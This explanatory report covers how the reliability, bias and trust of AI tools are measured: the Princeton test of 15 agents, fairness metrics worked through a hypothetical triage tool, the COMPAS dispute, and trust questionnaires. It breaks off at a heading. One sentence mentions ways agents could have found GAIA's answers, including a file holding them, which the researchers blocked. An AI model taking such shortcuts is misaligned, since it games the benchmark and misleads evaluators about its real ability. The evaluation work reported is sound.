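Here τ² is the variance of the true values and σ² the variance of the noise. Noise weakens correlations, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much. If two measures have reliabilities ρ_X and ρ_Y, then

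observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ_X × ρ_Y)

Unreliability limits validity. Because the true correlation between two measures can't exceed 1, their observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives the example of reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, which allow an observed correlation of at most 0.85 even if both measures capture exactly the same thing.

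The standard that evaluators compare the tool with may also be noisy. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) puts the reliability of scores on a spoken fluency test at 0.979 for the average of 80 raters and 0.371 for one rater. A perfect scoring tool could reach a correlation of 0.99 with the average, but only 0.61 with a single rater. Similarly, a triage tool may agree poorly with one nurse partly because that nurse's own judgments are noisy.

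Several papers from 2026 warn against applying these methods unchanged to language models, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as a repetition. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, point out that rerunning a prompt under deterministic scoring gives identical answers, so they vary the wording and the order of the answer options instead. Measured that way, a single prompt setting was a poor guide to a question's difficulty, with a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.965 between runs, but calls this fundamentally different from retesting people, whose mood and memory change between sittings. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects only its human data for noise, arguing that a language model has no equivalent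 of a person's test reliability.

Dividing by an estimated reliability can also produce impossible correlations. Li and Ni applied Spearman's correction to two measures of how difficult images were for a model to classify. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value for 70 of 100 image classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero.

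The coefficient may also reflect the test material more than the tool. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short answers against checklists. KR-20, a common index of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied. By the same logic, a hospital tool could look unreliable in a ward where the patients are much alike and more reliable in a ward where they vary more, even if its error rate stayed the same.

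### A test of 15 AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure several kinds of reliability together. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models all worked as agents that could use tools such as web browsers or booking systems, so they had more freedom than a typical decision tool.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA supplied 165 questions that require a general assistant to take steps such as browsing the web and reading files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the group used the remaining 26.

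For each model and benchmark, the researchers:

- ran every task five times, with the model's random sampling switched off where they could;
- had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with the typos and abbreviations of real users;
- injected faults such as timeouts and server errors with a probability of 20% per call;
- renamed data fields and changed the format of dates and numbers;
- asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100;
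- had GPT-4o check the records for broken rules, such as a wrong refund.

They turned the results into twelve metrics in four dimensions.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome consistency; similarity of the actions taken; similarity of their order; steadiness of cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy under faults, under changed formats and under paraphrase, each divided by normal accuracy |
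| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination (whether confidence is higher on tasks that succeed); Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of the violations |

The calibration error and the Brier score are each subtracted from 1, so that a higher score is better on every measure. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score to measure predictability.

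Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most handled injected faults well, but some did noticeably worse when a user reworded the request.

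Calibration improved clearly in the newer models, although nearly all remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models got worse. A model can thus learn to state its average success rate correctly without learning to predict which tasks it will fail. A user needs those predictions to decide which answers to check.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The authors suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs, but they did not test that explanation.

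Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, lists the same 15 agents, with Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned only as not yet evaluated. The results therefore cover models only up to May 2026, and newer models have since overtaken them. The dashboard also describes three ways agents could have found GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them, and how the group blocked each one.

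The study is good evidence that accuracy and consistency can improve at different rates. It is weaker evidence of how reliable any one model is in practice, because it included only 26 customer service tasks and ran each benchmark with only one software setup. Switching off random sampling may also have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

### Why safety stays out of the average

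The safety score uses the same product of probability and severity as Pan and colleagues' risk formula:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. A task with several violations gets the weight of its most severe one. The instructions to the GPT-4o judge describe exposing personal data as high severity, but the conversion to weights counts it as medium.

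Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of the overall average because serious violations are rare, and averaging would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does the worst possible harm in the other 1% would score 0.99. On the dashboard, every agent's safety score is higher than its overall reliability, so including safety would have raised the overall scores of all 15 agents. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint instead.

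Kaplan and Garrick's objection to expected values applies to the score even on its own, since an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks also gets 0.99. The dashboard reports frequency and severity separately, though.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two agents with equal accuracy can differ in reliability. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its users can find those tasks and put safeguards around them, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time. In their appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would also bring reliability, because an agent that is always right is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete certainty. But they argue that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that harder benchmarks keep appearing.

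The formula for outcome consistency shows how large such differences can be. For a given accuracy a, outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)², the value it takes when every task has the same success rate. It can range from 0.36 to 1 at 80% accuracy, from 0.64 to 1 at 90%, and from 0.96 to 1 at 99%. The objection therefore gets closer to correct as accuracy rises, but at 90% it is still mostly wrong about consistency. It also doesn't apply to accuracy under new conditions, which can fall sharply even after a perfect test score.

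The dashboard's figures support treating consistency as separate from accuracy, but they give less support for treating the overall reliability score that way. Two agents with accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9% had outcome consistencies of 0.55 and 0.67, and the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, reached 0.80. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency is about 0.43. The correlation between accuracy and the overall reliability score is about 0.92, so ranking these agents by overall reliability gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

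Much of that comes from the Brier score. If an agent always claims complete certainty, one minus its Brier score equals its accuracy, so an overconfident agent can raise its "predictability" just by getting more tasks right. The paper describes its metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this one is not. A buyer comparing two tools would learn more from outcome consistency and calibration error, each reported next to accuracy, than from the overall score.

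## What counts as bias, and how is it measured?

Repeated runs would show whether the hospital tool keeps missing the same 20 patients, but not whether it is biased, which depends partly on what people mean by the word. A NIST publication, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), cites an international standard that defines bias as "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". The faulty ruler that adds the same amount to every height is biased by that definition. *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) uses the term for performance or outcomes that are unjust, inaccurate or otherwise unequal because of people's race, gender or other attributes. The ruler would be biased in Birhane's sense only if it added more for some people than for others.

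### Four kinds of bias

Somebody who calls a decision tool biased may mean any of these:

| Kind of bias | Example in the invented hospital |
|---|---|
| Statistical bias | The tool flags 17% of patients when 10% are urgent |
| Difference in performance between groups | The tool finds 90% of urgent patients in group A and 65% in group B |
| Bias in the data or the target label | Staff recorded some urgent patients in group B as non-urgent |
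| Bias of the users | Nurses overrule the tool more often when it flags somebody from group B |

Statistical bias is the expected value of an estimate minus the true value:

bias = E[θ̂] − θ

If the hospital used the tool's flags to estimate the share of urgent patients, and always got 17%, the bias would be 7 percentage points. The formula averages over everyone, so a tool that overestimated urgency in one group and underestimated it in the other could have no statistical bias.

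A hospital can calculate accurate error rates only if it knows which patients were really urgent. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses the term "label bias" for imperfectly observed outcomes. Suppose group B had 50 urgent patients instead of 40, and staff recorded the other ten as non-urgent because they took those patients' pain less seriously. If the tool missed those ten as well, its true sensitivity in group B would be 52%, but the sensitivity calculated from the hospital's records would still be 65%. Developers can also choose the wrong target, for example by predicting patients' health costs when they want to know who is ill.

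Users can add their own biases, such as automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily. If nurses follow a tool's advice more readily for one group of patients than for another, care can be unequal even if the tool's error rates are the same for both groups.

Schwartz and colleagues classify biases by their source:

- Systemic bias comes from institutions whose procedures favour some social groups over others, often because most people are simply following the existing rules.
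- Statistical and computational bias comes from systematic errors in data and models, for example when the training sample doesn't represent the population.
- Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts of the people who commission, build and use the system.

The gap between groups A and B could have any of several causes, none of which requires prejudice. Patients in group B may have thin medical records because they live far from a clinic. The developer may have trained the tool mostly on patients like those in group A, or triage nurses may write vaguer notes about group B. Retraining the tool on more patients from group B would help most if the training sample were the problem, but might do little about vague notes.

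### Group measures

Most group measures use the tool's true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). True negatives are non-urgent patients the tool does not flag, and false negatives are urgent patients it misses.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ all patients | 18% | 15.5% | 2.5 points |
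| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| False alarm rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| Urgent share of unflagged patients | FN ÷ (FN + TN) | 1.2% | 4.1% | −2.9 points |

The tool is therefore unbiased by one of these measures and badly biased by another. Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the number of urgent patients the tool flagged. For sensitivity, that number is divided by all urgent patients, and for precision, by all flagged patients.

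Measuring selection rates doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that they are widely used where no such answers exist. US agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If this hiring test were applied to the hospital's tool, the tool would pass, since 15.5% is 86% of 18%. A test of selection rates alone would therefore miss the gap in sensitivity. It would also fail a tool that made no errors if urgent conditions were much rarer in one group.

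If a tool gives probabilities, evaluators can check calibration within groups. For every score s, the share of urgent patients should match the score in both groups:

P(urgent | score s, group A) = P(urgent | score s, group B) = s

The hospital tool is perfectly calibrated overall when it gives every flagged patient a 47% chance of being urgent and everyone else a 2.4% chance. It isn't calibrated within groups, because 50% of flagged patients in group A are urgent, compared with 42% in group B. An unflagged patient in group B is more than three times as likely to be urgent as one in group A, although both get the same 2.4% score.

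Gaps measured in small groups are uncertain. The hospital's 25-point gap in sensitivity is based on 60 urgent patients in one group and 40 in the other, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 8 to 42 points. According to Schwartz and colleagues, US courts have used significance tests to judge whether a disparity could be due to chance, but disagree on whether it must also be large enough to matter in practice.

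*Assessing Risks of Biases in Cognitive Decision Support Systems* (Lai, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) tested a face recognition model on photographs from the 1990s. The model failed to recognise women 12.3% of the time and men 7.5% of the time. It made no mistakes on Native American or Pacific Islander faces, but the whole database had only 1,199 people, so those groups may have been too small for a perfect score to mean much.

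Lai and colleagues also weight each group's error rates by their cost and call the result a "risk" of bias. With equal weights it is 0.124 for women and 0.075 for men. Each figure is really an estimate of risk for one group, like the hospital tool's cost per patient in A or in B. The bias is the difference between the groups. (In another example, for people born in the 1930s, the paper applies a tenfold weight to the wrong error rate and gets 0.209, whereas its own formula gives 0.033.)

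### Why the measures can conflict

Groups A and B have the same share of urgent patients, known as the base rate. When base rates differ, making one measure equal between groups usually makes another unequal.

If n patients have a base rate p, and the tool has sensitivity s and false alarm rate f, it correctly flags n × p × s patients and wrongly flags n × (1 − p) × f. Its precision is therefore:

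precision = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Solving for the false alarm rate gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses:

f = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × s

If two groups have the same precision and the same sensitivity but different base rates, their false alarm rates have to differ. Suppose 10% of patients in group A and 20% in group B were urgent, and the tool had a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% in both groups. Its precision would be 50% in A and 69% in B. To bring precision in B down to 50% at the same sensitivity, the tool would have to wrongly flag 22.5% of B's non-urgent patients.

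A tool that never raises a false alarm is an exception. Its precision is 100% in both groups, and it could miss the same share of urgent patients in each. But an unflagged patient would then be more likely to be urgent in the group with the higher base rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar theorem for probabilities. They consider three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for positive cases in both groups, and the same average score for negative cases in both groups. Call these two averages a and b. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so:

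p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

With two different values of p, this can hold for both groups only if a = 1 and b = 0, meaning the tool gives every positive case 100% and every negative case 0%. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that satisfying the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. These results apply however the scores are produced, whether by nurses or by software.

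*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a tool can be calibrated and also have equal rates of one kind of error across groups, such as missed cases. But the resulting tool is no better than an existing one with some of its predictions randomised.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, work out how much inequality remains when the conditions don't all hold. For a tool that is calibrated overall and predicts a yes-or-no outcome, they show that:

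score imbalance + miscalibration = Brier score × (B's share of positives − B's share of negatives)

Score imbalance compares the average scores of people in the two groups who had the same outcome. Miscalibration compares outcomes across the two groups for people who had the same score. Both are weighted averages. Elzayn and Goldin call their combined total the "total unfairness budget", and it shrinks as the tool gets more accurate. In their experiments on benchmark data, many methods for making predictions fairer mostly replaced one kind of unfairness with the other. When these methods reduced accuracy, they tended to increase the total.

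The budget is a net figure, so it can be zero even when the tool treats groups very differently. Group B makes up 40% of the hospital's urgent patients and 40% of its non-urgent patients, so its budget is zero. But urgent patients in B get lower scores than urgent patients in A (−0.0027 after weighting), and patients in B are on balance more urgent than patients in A with the same score (+0.0027). These entries cancel out, although both are signs that the tool underestimates urgency in group B. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that unfairness in one direction can offset unfairness in another, and say that this doesn't make the unfairness ethically acceptable.

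### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that gives criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. It uses a questionnaire that doesn't ask about race. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, denied this.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters matched the scores to court records and looked for new arrests within two years. They treated scores of 5 and above, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as "higher risk".

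| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score | 59% | 35% |
| Higher-risk score, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk score, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case for bias on differences in error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45% of black defendants had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, 48% of white defendants had received a low-risk score, compared with 28% of black defendants.

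Northpointe relied on precision, which was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Its earlier study had also found that COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, with concordance scores of 67% and 69%. Northpointe called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores.

Both sides' figures come from the same counts, and Chouldechova's formula connects them. Because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again, and precision was similar for both groups, the error rates could not have been equal. She calculates that if the tool had had the same precision and false alarm rate for black defendants as for white defendants, it would have missed about 70% of the black defendants who were arrested again, instead of 28%.

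The disagreement was therefore mainly about whether to assess bias from the judge's perspective or the defendant's. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and Northpointe dismissed ProPublica's error rates as having "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know how likely they are to be labelled dangerous anyway. ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

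Northpointe objected that combining medium and high scores had inflated the false alarm rate. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica replied that the disparity was even greater when it counted only high scores. Black defendants who had no new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to get a high score. ProPublica had also found that, after controlling for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score.

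Chouldechova found something similar among people with no new arrest. Black defendants' odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times those of white defendants, and 1.72 times after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The remaining gap is harder to interpret because the questionnaire also covers things like employment and housing, which she did not adjust for.

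Some of ProPublica's other arguments were weaker because they depended on the cut-off for the higher-risk category. ProPublica pointed out that COMPAS had put 59% of black defendants in that category, while 51% had new arrests, and 35% of white defendants, while 39% had new arrests. But black defendants' scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, so counting only scores of 8 and above as higher-risk would have flagged about 30% of them, well below the 51% who had new arrests.

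ProPublica also compared likelihood ratios, which show how much a higher-risk score multiplies the odds of a new arrest. The ratios were 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. In ProPublica's own table, 63% of black defendants with a higher-risk score reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants with one, because the black defendants started from a higher base rate. ProPublica nonetheless concluded that a white defendant with a higher-risk score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one.

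Even people who know the subject well mix up the denominators of error rates. ProPublica once wrote that 45% of black "higher risk" defendants were misclassified, but 45% is the share of black defendants without a new arrest who got a higher-risk score. Of the black defendants with a higher-risk score, 37% had no new arrest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* makes the same kind of mistake when it defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have a trait.

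*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing error in ProPublica's data inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected the predictive values that Northpointe relied on but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

A more serious problem for both sides is that an arrest isn't the same as a crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people who appear not to have reoffended probably did. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the base rates, error rates and precision could all be misleading. Corbett-Davies and Goel say this has happened with minor drug offences, for which black and white offenders are often arrested at different rates. They suggest instead predicting arrests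 for violent crime, for which researchers believe the bias is smaller.

### Unequal results from a sound tool

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are to be expected from an accurate tool if the distribution of risk differs between groups. Suppose a tool calculates every patient's exact chance of being urgent, which is either 60% or 20%, and flags everyone at 60%.

| | Patients at 60% | Patients at 20% | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Precision |
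|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 100 | 100 | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| Group Y | 50 | 150 | 50% | 14% | 60% |

The tool applies the same rule to everybody and uses all knowable information as well as possible, but its error rates differ widely between the groups. To equalise them, the hospital would have to leave some group X patients with a 60% risk unflagged or flag some group Y patients with a 20% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if it helps, and then apply one threshold to everyone.

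In the original hospital example, if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for reviewing a patient is a risk of about 2%. Unflagged patients have a 1.2% chance of being urgent in group A and a 4.1% chance in group B. Applying the same threshold to both groups would therefore mean reviewing only flagged patients in A and everyone in B, which also has the lowest expected loss of the policies considered earlier. The false alarm rates would be 10% in A and 100% in B. That gap would look like severe bias, but the hospital would no longer miss any urgent patients in B.

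Hedden (2021) goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that only one of eleven proposed statistical criteria, calibration within groups, may be necessary for fairness. A clearly fair tool can violate the others even when base rates are equal. For example, if another group had 200 patients who each had a 40% chance of being urgent, its base rate would match group X's, but the tool would flag none of them. The tool's sensitivity would be 75% in X and zero in the other group. Hedden accepts that such a gap may be evidence of unfairness, but denies that it is unfair in itself.

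The best reply is that real tools can't measure anyone's exact chance. Those 200 patients may all appear to be at 40% only because the tool lacks the information that would tell them apart. This harms the urgent patients it misses, who have done nothing to deserve a worse service than urgent patients in group X.

Some philosophers therefore judge a tool by whether its use reflects care for each group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. For COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.5 for black defendants and 0.8 for white defendants, so false positives outnumbered false negatives only for black defendants. Different base rates can also change the ratio.

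### Equal results from an unfair tool

The simplest way to equalize error rates is to make the tool worse. If the hospital reduced sensitivity in group A from 90% to 65%, the 25-point gap would disappear, but the tool would miss another 15 urgent patients in group A without helping anyone in group B.

Calibration is also easy to satisfy without treating people fairly. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. A bank could base its risk scores only on neighbourhood and ignore income and credit history. If black and white applicants in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated by race, but the bank still turns away creditworthy black applicants who live in high-risk areas. A developer could accidentally do the same by leaving out important information.

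A tool that is calibrated for one pair of groups may not be calibrated for another. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but not by sex. Among people with a score of 7, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. A court that treated men and women with the same score alike would therefore detain some women who were less dangerous than men it released. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the more general objection that, unless a tool is perfectly accurate, its scores can't be calibrated for every group a person belongs to.

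A common way of testing language models has the same limitation. Evaluators give the model the same record twice, changing only the patient's sex or ethnicity, and see whether the recommendation changes. This is closer to actual use than BBQ, whose questions about stereotypes don't involve a decision about a patient or an applicant. Evaluators don't need to know the correct answer, but they do need to repeat the runs, because an inconsistent model will sometimes change its answer even when the record is the same. Passing the test shows that a model ignores the label, but the model may still be less accurate for one group, as a score that ignored sex was for women.

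Comparisons between groups can also miss unfairness to individuals. Schwartz and colleagues note that US disability law often concerns "screening out", where someone loses a job opportunity because a disability makes them do badly on a test. This can happen even when disabled and non-disabled applicants have equal average results, and an employer might still have to change the process for a particular person. NIST also warns that a system with balanced predictions may be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

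The impossibility theorem doesn't explain the hospital's 25-point gap, because the two groups have equal base rates. The hospital might still argue that urgent conditions are harder to recognise in group B. Lazar and Stone, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, consider a tool unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for others. The hospital could start by asking clinicians to read the records of the 14 missed patients, mixed in with non-urgent ones. If the clinicians can pick out the urgent cases, the tool is failing to use information it already has. If they can't, the hospital needs to find out whether another question or measurement at triage would help identify those cases.

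## How is trust measured, and how does it differ from reliance?

The hospital tool would do less harm in group B if the nurses knew about its weakness there and rechecked the patients it didn't flag. Whether they recheck them depends partly on how much they trust the tool.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that another person or a machine will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. This is the most widely used definition of trust in AI.

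Other researchers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or an action that puts somebody at risk. Lee and See distinguish these definitions using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour. A nurse might believe that the tool caught most of last month's heart attacks, come to trust it, intend to follow its flags, and then follow them.

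Workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect behaviour, so trust and reliance can diverge. A nurse who trusts the tool may be too busy to open it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little trust in AI's answers, citing hallucinations and poor mathematics, but used them anyway. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

Trustworthiness is a property of an AI tool, whereas trust and reliance are properties of its users, but researchers often confuse the three terms. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026) promise metrics for "measuring trust" in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, but their review is about robustness and explainability, which are properties of a tool. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of measures, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that some researchers call users' behaviour "demonstrated trust"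 and the system's trustworthiness "actual trust". Anyone who reads that an AI tool scored well on trust should therefore check whether the researchers questioned its users, watched them or only tested the tool.

### Trusted or not, trustworthy or not

Because trust and trustworthiness are separate, there are four possible combinations:

| | The tool is trustworthy | The tool is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
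| **Nurses trust it** | Justified trust: they benefit from good advice | Overtrust: they may follow bad advice |
| **Nurses don't trust it** | Undertrust: they may waste good advice | Justified caution: they check or ignore bad advice |

Lee and See give examples of both mismatches. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. (Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but other researchers use that word for active suspicion.)

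In practice, trust is a matter of degree. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, which is different from the calibration of a tool's probabilities. They also consider how specific trust is. For example, a nurse who trusts the hospital tool equally for every patient might trust it about the right amount in group A, where it finds 90% of urgent cases, but too much in group B, where it finds 65%.

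### Trust questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people. The most common questionnaire in research on AI is one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. People rate its 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian and colleagues considered trust and distrust opposite ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12.

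Other questionnaires cover different topics, so two studies can both report "trust" after asking about quite different things. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) describes one with 19 questions, whose subscales include familiarity, understanding and the intentions of the developers, and another in which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in certain ways. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) lists a recent chatbot questionnaire that includes attachment and faith.

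A questionnaire can also fail to separate the parts of trust it is meant to measure. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used 11 questions intended to cover benevolence, integrity and competence. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, too closely to treat as distinct (they lacked discriminant validity), so the researchers merged them.

Individual questions can be weak too. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found that "I am familiar with the system" had the lowest correlations with the rest of the Jian scale, between 0.33 and 0.39. This isn't very surprising, since a nurse may be familiar with a tool but distrust it because it often breaks down.

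### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the Jian scale on AI in a preregistered experiment with 1,485 participants. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, and completed the scale after each one. One of the two systems worked well and the other did not. The bad chatbot claimed that 50 was bigger than 5,000, and the bad car approached a pedestrian crossing without appearing to slow down.

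The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a proposed set of underlying qualities, or factors, explains the pattern in people's answers. They compared a model with a single factor, running from distrust to trust, with one that had separate factors for trust and distrust.

| Measure of fit | Target | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (lower is better) | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
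| SRMR (lower is better) | at most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI (higher is better) | at least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model missed all three targets. The two-factor model met two but missed the RMSEA target by a wide margin, so the study is stronger evidence against a single factor than for exactly two. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found correlations of about −0.95. Positive emotions correlated at 0.41 with trust but only at −0.17 with distrust, which would be odd if distrust were simply the reverse of trust.

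Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the statements could by itself have produced the second factor. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive, and people sometimes misread or skim negative statements. The researchers see theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, but they don't regard the question as settled.

If trust and distrust are separate, a single score can hide important differences between users. For example, a nurse who is new to the hospital tool and has no strong feelings about it might average 2.0 on the trust statements and 2.0 on the distrust statements. Another nurse, who has used it for a year, relies on it for chest pain but double-checks all its advice about children. She might average 5.0 for trust and 6.2 for distrust. Reversing the distrust ratings gives both nurses an overall score of 3.7, even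 though the new nurse may need an introduction to the tool and the experienced one may have a fault to report.

Scharowski and colleagues advise against calculating an overall score. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they disagree. They argue that the 12 answers are consistent enough to be measuring something similar, and that a more general kind of trust may lie behind both factors. Their first point is fairly weak, because two sets of questions that correlate strongly will also look consistent when combined. Reporting two averages requires no extra questions, and readers who want one number can still calculate it.

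McGrath and colleagues also developed a three-question version for studies that need to measure trust repeatedly. It asks whether people are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. In their experiments, it detected differences between good and bad systems and predicted whether people said they would follow the advice, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone actually followed it. Because all three questions are positively worded, the short version can't measure distrust separately.

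Even a perfect questionnaire would not show whether the trust was justified. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of how well people use generative AI, points out that neither a high nor a low trust score shows good judgement. If the nurses rate their trust in the hospital tool at 6 out of 7, that rating does not reveal what they do when the tool is wrong.

### Measuring what people do

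The simplest measures of reliance count how often people agree with a tool. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two of them:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the tool ÷ all decisions

switch fraction = decisions changed to match the tool ÷ decisions that initially differed from it

For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which shows how far somebody moved towards the tool's answer:

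weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |advice − initial estimate|

If a nurse puts a patient's chance of being urgent at 20%, the tool says 60%, and the nurse settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that the nurse ignored the advice and 1 means that she adopted it completely. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down in their appendix.)

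None of these three measures accounts for whether the advice was correct. Over-reliance means following wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, so researchers need to know the correct answer to measure either. To find out whether the advice changed a person's decision, they also need to know what the person would have decided without it.

Self-reports are an imperfect measure of how much people rely on a tool. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated only moderately (0.43) with how often people followed the AI's advice.

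### Deciding twice

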